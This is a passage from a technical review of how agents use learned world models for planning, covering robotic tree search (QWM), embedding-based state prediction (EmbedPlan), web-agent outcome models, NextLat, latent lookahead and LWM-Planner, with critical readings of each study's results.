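Recent work applies tree search to robotics, where real data are expensive and contact is hard to predict. *Q-Learning With World Models* (Dong, Jia and colleagues, 2026) introduces QWM, an agent that learns its policy and value estimates only from real experience, which keeps the forward model's errors out of training. QWM uses the model only to choose actions, by searching a short tree of predicted futures that starts with several proposals from the policy. On two sets of simulated manipulation tasks, Robomimic and LIBERO, it learned faster and performed better than strong earlier methods.

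QWM scores each node in a way that limits the damage from bad predictions. The score is the average of two estimates:

$$V = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(V_Q + V_r\right)$$

$V_Q$ is the learned value of the actions available at that node, with no further prediction. $V_r$ is the predicted reward plus the value of the next predicted state, discounted by $\lambda$. Each level of the tree therefore halves the influence of the level below. If the values at depth $D$ are wrong by at most $\delta$, the score of an action at the root changes by at most $(\lambda/2)^D\,\delta$, which is no more than an eighth of $\delta$ at a depth of three. However, the search depends heavily on the learned value, and breadth-first search in MuZero showed that errors in that value can harm planning.

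For tasks with physical-state input, QWM's forward model is a small network trained on squared error in positions and other physical quantities. For camera input, Dong and colleagues adapted a video model with 5 billion parameters. Neither is a latent forward model like MuZero's, but the search uses their predictions in the same way.

*Rollback* (2026) tests how much the world model's accuracy matters when the search stays in place. In its block-extraction task, the agent must push blocks out of a structure one after another without collapsing it. Normally the world model continues to learn from the agent's real attempts. Freezing it after its initial training on the task reduced the average number of blocks extracted in a row from 2.60 to 1.90, and the share of pushes that hit the right block from 89.33% to 78.67%. The percentages suggest 150 trials per version. If so, chance alone would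 rarely produce a drop of 11 points.

The other ablation kept updating the world model and running the search, but trained the policy on the reward of single rollouts instead of values averaged over whole branches of the tree. Contact fell to 77.33%, about as low as with the frozen model, and only 59.33% of attempts succeeded, the lowest rate of any version. So averaging over branches mattered at least as much as updating the model. Performance probably fell in this ablation because one random rollout gives a very noisy label, and with the frozen model because its prediction errors build up over the long series of contacts the task requires.

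## Language models and language agents that predict hidden states

Language models also compute latent states. For each token (a word or part of a word), the network produces a vector called a hidden state, which it uses to predict the next token. Averaging the hidden states over a text gives a single vector called an embedding. Some researchers train a forward model to predict these vectors and use it as a simulator for planning. Others use the prediction only as a training signal to improve the language model's own hidden states, much as EfficientZero's consistency loss improves its encoder.

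### EmbedPlan: simulating actions described in words

A language model can simulate an action by writing out a description of the result, but this is slow when an agent has many plans to compare. Shlomi, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Textual Planning with Explicit Latent Transitions*, built a system called EmbedPlan that predicts the embedding of the result instead. It works in three steps:

1. A frozen language model encodes a description of the state, such as "block 3 is clear, the robotic arm is empty", and a description of the action, such as "pick up block 3".
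2. A small network with fewer than 500,000 parameters predicts the embedding of the next state.
3. A program compares the prediction with the embeddings of a list of known states and returns the most similar one.

The network is trained with a contrastive loss rather than squared error. The loss rewards predictions that are more similar to the true next state than to 127 other states. A second term compares the network's predictions for up to 50 different actions from the same starting state, and favors the prediction for the action actually taken being closest to the true next state.

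The data come from nine classical planning domains, such as stacking blocks, loading a ferry and delivering packages. The data cover 67 problems, about 260,000 states and nearly 3 million transitions, all from optimal plans. In the main test, the network had to find the true next state among 128 candidates. The table shows how often it ranked the true state in its top five, with Llama-3.3-70B as the encoder. Random guessing would do so 3.9% of the time.

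| Test | True state in top five |
|---|---|
| New transitions from known problems | 99.7% |
| New problems in a known domain | 54.6% |
| The same, with one network for all nine domains | 37.2% |
| New domain, after training on the other eight | 9.2% |
| New domain, after training on one other | 6.6% |

Moving to new problems explains only part of the fall from 99.7% to 54.6%, because the wrong candidates also became harder to rule out. Shlomi and colleagues drew these candidates from the whole domain for known problems, so many involved different objects, but for new problems they drew them all from the same problem as the correct one.

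The failure on new domains is clear, however. Shlomi and colleagues found that the encoders group states by problem, apparently because of the objects' names, rather than by their role in a plan. "Pick up block A" and "board car 1" are similar operations, but their wording doesn't show it. Larger encoders did better on new problems within a domain, where the smallest reached only 26.8%, but they also grouped states by problem.

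### Why a near miss can be the wrong state

Most of EmbedPlan's mistakes on new problems were near misses. When Shlomi and colleagues inspected 50 errors per domain, 78% of the retrieved states came from the right problem, and these typically differed from the correct state in two facts. In one example, the arm should have been holding block B with block C on the table, but the retrieved state had the two blocks swapped. The two descriptions use almost the same words, so an encoder trained on language places them close together.

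Retrieval also changes which prediction errors matter. If the nearest other state is a distance $m$ from the true one, any prediction less than $m/2$ from the truth retrieves the right state, and the error doesn't carry into the next step. Suppose the nearest neighbor is 0.1 away for one state and 1 away for another. A model with errors of 0.04 and 0.4 on these states retrieves both correctly. A model with an error of 0.06 on each can get the first one wrong, although its mean squared error is about 22 times lower.

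Predicting the wrong state harms a plan more than a small position error does on Push-T. If the next action is to put block B on another block, an arm holding block C cannot do it, and every later prediction starts from a situation that the plan never reaches. On known problems, EmbedPlan's top candidate was correct 92.1% of the time, so a ten-step plan would be correct about 44% of the time if errors were independent. On new problems, the top candidate was correct 20.1% of the time, which gives about 4% for two steps under the same assumption. A planner could keep the five best candidates at each step, but after four steps it would have 625 chains and no way to tell which one is correct.

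Shlomi and colleagues also tested the network on whole optimal plans, giving it the true current state at every step so that errors could not build up. On known problems with new action sequences, the true next state was in the top five for an average of 51.2% of the steps in a plan, and for every step in 22.6% of plans. On new problems, these figures fell to 10.1% and 3.3%. The study tested only prediction, as no planner used the model to choose actions. It also did not measure whether EmbedPlan is faster than a language model that writes out each state.

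A planner would also need a way to score how close a predicted state is to the goal. Shlomi and colleagues tested whether the distance between a state's embedding and the goal's embedding reflects the number of actions needed to get there. Across 21,003 pairs, the correlation was near zero for every encoder once they controlled for text length. Even with perfect predictions, distances in these embeddings would therefore give a planner almost no guidance.

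Removing the loss term that compares actions lowered the top-five score on new problems from 54.6% to 35.3%. The network's five best guesses at which action had led to a given state included the right one 16.2% of the time with the term and 4.8% without it.

### Telling the outcomes of web actions apart

*Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026) trains a model entirely on the differences between actions and tests whether this improves an agent's choices. The model writes text, so it is not strictly a latent forward model, but it addresses the same mismatch between prediction and choice. A click often changes only a small part of a web page, so when a model learns to reproduce the whole next page, most of its output is the same for every candidate action.

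The team merged 2,839 recorded browsing sessions wherever they passed through the same page, which gave 7,730 decision points with known results for several actions. The model receives the task, the history, the current page and one action, and describes what will happen. A second language model, the judge, receives the description and two real pages, one that followed the action and one that followed a different action from the same starting page. The model gets a reward when the judge picks the right page. Because the judge is not given the action, the description has to contain the difference between the two pages.

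On held-out decision points, the judge picked correctly 80.8% of the time with the new model, compared with 50% for guessing. Two earlier web models, WebDreamer and WebWorld, reached 74.5% and 70.2%. A model trained on the same data to write out the full next page reached only 47.8%. The gap between the new model and the full-page model probably exaggerates the benefit of the new objective, because the full-page model did worse than the same network before training (62.9%). With two other judges, the new model beat the best earlier one by 3 to 4 points.

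The team then used WebPRMBench to measure how predicted outcomes affect action ranking. Each question in this benchmark has one preferred action and four rejected ones. A 7-billion-parameter language model ranked the actions with or without predicted outcomes, and the table shows how often it ranked the preferred action first.

| Information given to the ranker | Ranker trained on preferences | Untrained ranker |
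|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 55.8% | 42.8% |
| Actions and WebWorld's predictions | 67.6% | 51.5% |
| Actions and the new model's predictions | 72.7% | 54.7% |

Predicted outcomes clearly helped. The smaller advantage over WebWorld may come partly from different training data, since the team did not run this test on the full-page model trained on the same data.

Finally, the team ran complete agents on WebArena-Lite, a set of tasks on working copies of websites, with GPT-4o choosing the actions. The agent solved 13.9% of tasks when it acted directly, 21.8% when it proposed five actions and ranked them, and 28.5% when it also saw each action's predicted outcome. The percentages are consistent with a set of 165 tasks, so the agent solved 11 more tasks with the predictions, which could still be chance. This experiment tests planning, although the agent looks only one step ahead. It doesn't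 show that the training objective caused the improvement, because the team did not run the agent with any other world model.

### NextLat: predicting the next hidden state during training

A transformer can look back at every earlier token, so it has little reason to condense the past into its current hidden state. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, add such a reason with a training method called NextLat. A small forward model receives the hidden state $h_t$ and the next token, which takes the place of the action, and predicts the next hidden state. It repeats this for $d$ steps, always using the real tokens. The loss is

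$$L = L_{\text{token}} + \frac{\lambda_1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} \ell(\hat h_{t+i}, h_{t+i}) + \frac{\lambda_2}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} \text{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid h_{t+i}) \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid \hat h_{t+i})\big)$$

$L_{\text{token}}$ is the ordinary next-token prediction loss. The function $\ell$ behaves like a squared error for small differences and like an absolute error for large ones. The last term compares the token probabilities computed from the real and the predicted hidden states. As in EfficientZero, training treats the real hidden state as a fixed target.

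Teoh and colleagues prove that if the token predictions and the hidden-state predictions are both exact, the hidden state must contain everything in the past that helps to predict the future. This is because $h_t$ alone gives the probabilities of the next token, and the forward model gives the hidden state after any token, so repeating these two steps gives the probability of any continuation. The proof does not establish how much of this information the hidden state keeps when the predictions are only approximately right.

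After training, the developer discards the forward model, and the language model generates text as usual. The planning tests therefore measure whether the language model got better at solving puzzles, not whether its forward model could guide a search.

In Countdown, the model must combine given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. Teoh and colleagues trained on 500,000 problems and tested on targets the models had not seen. They compared NextLat with multi-token prediction, which trains the model to predict several future tokens at once, and with a variant called joint multi-token prediction.

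| Training method | 1 step ahead | 4 steps | 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| NextLat | 54.2% | 57.4% | 57.8% |
| Multi-token prediction | 39.2% | 49.7% | 57.3% |
| Joint multi-token prediction | 39.0% | 49.4% | 55.0% |

A model with ordinary next-token training solved 33.1%, and the Belief State Transformer, which trains a second transformer alongside the first, solved 42.3%. NextLat leads by 15 points when the methods look one step ahead, but it leads multi-token prediction by only half a point at eight steps. On this task, predicting hidden states taught the model to look ahead with little compute, and predicting enough future tokens worked nearly as well.

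The gap was wider on a graph puzzle. Several separate arms lead out from a central node, and the model must write the path from the center to a given end node. Only the first step is hard, because the model must first identify which arm contains the end node. NextLat solved close to 100% of puzzles with two, five and seven arms. The Belief State Transformer solved the two smaller graphs but began to fail at seven arms, and none of the other methods solved all three.

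Teoh and colleagues also trained models on 91 million random taxi routes through Manhattan. Every model chose a legal next turn 100% of the time, so a one-step test could not distinguish them. They then replaced 75% of each model's choices with random legal detours and measured the percentage of routes that were still valid. Ordinary training scored 85%, joint multi-token prediction scored 87%, and multi-token prediction and NextLat scored 95% each.

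### Latent lookahead before choosing a token

In *Thinking into the Future*, Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2026) let a language model look ahead while it generates text. At chosen positions, the model feeds its latest hidden state back in as if it were the next token, computes another hidden state, and repeats this for several steps before choosing the next real token. The researchers train the first of these hidden states to predict the next token, the second to predict the one after, and so on. The loss compares predicted tokens with real ones, so the method has no latent prediction error. The lookahead also doesn't take an action as input, so the model cannot use it to compare candidate actions one by one.

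The hidden states can instead represent several continuations at once. In a 4 by 4 Sudoku, Noci and colleagues decoded the first hidden state into probabilities for the four digits. The probability of the correct digit rose as the model added lookahead steps, because each hidden state can use information from the later ones.

The main comparison uses small two-layer transformers trained from scratch. One baseline adds the same number of blank "pause" tokens before the answer, which gives the model extra computation without training it to look ahead.

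| Task | Latent lookahead | Pause tokens | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 by 4 Sudoku | 93.5% | 86.0% | 78.0% |
| 9 by 9 Sudoku | 35.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| ProsQA (finding a path in a graph) | 91.8% | 82.5% | 80.5% |
| Maze | 21.5% | 19.5% | 18.5% |

The gains on Sudoku are large, but on about 200 test mazes the method solved only six more than ordinary training did, which is within the noise. Extra depth does not explain the Sudoku result, since an ordinary transformer with 32 layers solved 80.0% of the small puzzles. Noci and colleagues also removed the training targets for the intermediate hidden states. The model still beat ordinary training but did worse than the full method, so both the extra computation and the lookahead targets contribute.

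The method's benefits did not carry over to existing language models. When Noci and colleagues added it while fine-tuning two models, of 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, on mathematics and logic problems, the results were mixed and overall about the same as without it.

### Agents that imagine the next state in text

Holt, Luyten and colleagues (2026) present LWM-Planner in *Fact-Augmented Lookahead Planning for LLM Agents*. The agent searches ahead before every move, using a language model as the simulator. They call the simulator a "latent world model", but it predicts text. The language model proposes up to four actions, writes the next observation and reward for each, and repeats this to a depth of three. It then estimates the value of the final situations. A full tree contains 84 simulated steps, each of which needs a call to the language model.

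After each episode, the agent extracts short facts, such as "(1,0) is a hole" in a game about crossing a frozen lake. It keeps a fact only if adding it lowers the simulator's next-step prediction error on that episode. It then includes the kept facts in every later prompt.

Holt and colleagues measured planning directly by testing complete agents. On 134 household tasks in the text environment ALFWorld, the average total reward was 10.4 for the full LWM-Planner agent, 8.5 for an agent with learned facts but no search, and 5.0 for ReAct, which had neither. The facts therefore added more than the search did, and the uncertainty ranges of the two best agents overlap. On the frozen lake, two agents that searched without learned facts scored −56 and −83, compared with 32 for LWM-Planner and 20 for the agent with facts but no search.

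These results suggest that searching with an uninformed simulator helps little. But the prompts that propose actions and estimate values also include the facts, so better simulation may not be the cause of the higher reward.

Errors can still build up when an agent predicts states as text. Song and Cai (2026), in *Agentic vs. Parametric World Models*, warn that false details in the states that language agents imagine can persist and influence later decisions. But a person or a program can read a text prediction and check each fact in it, whereas EmbedPlan's prediction has to be matched to a known state before anyone can tell which block the arm is holding.
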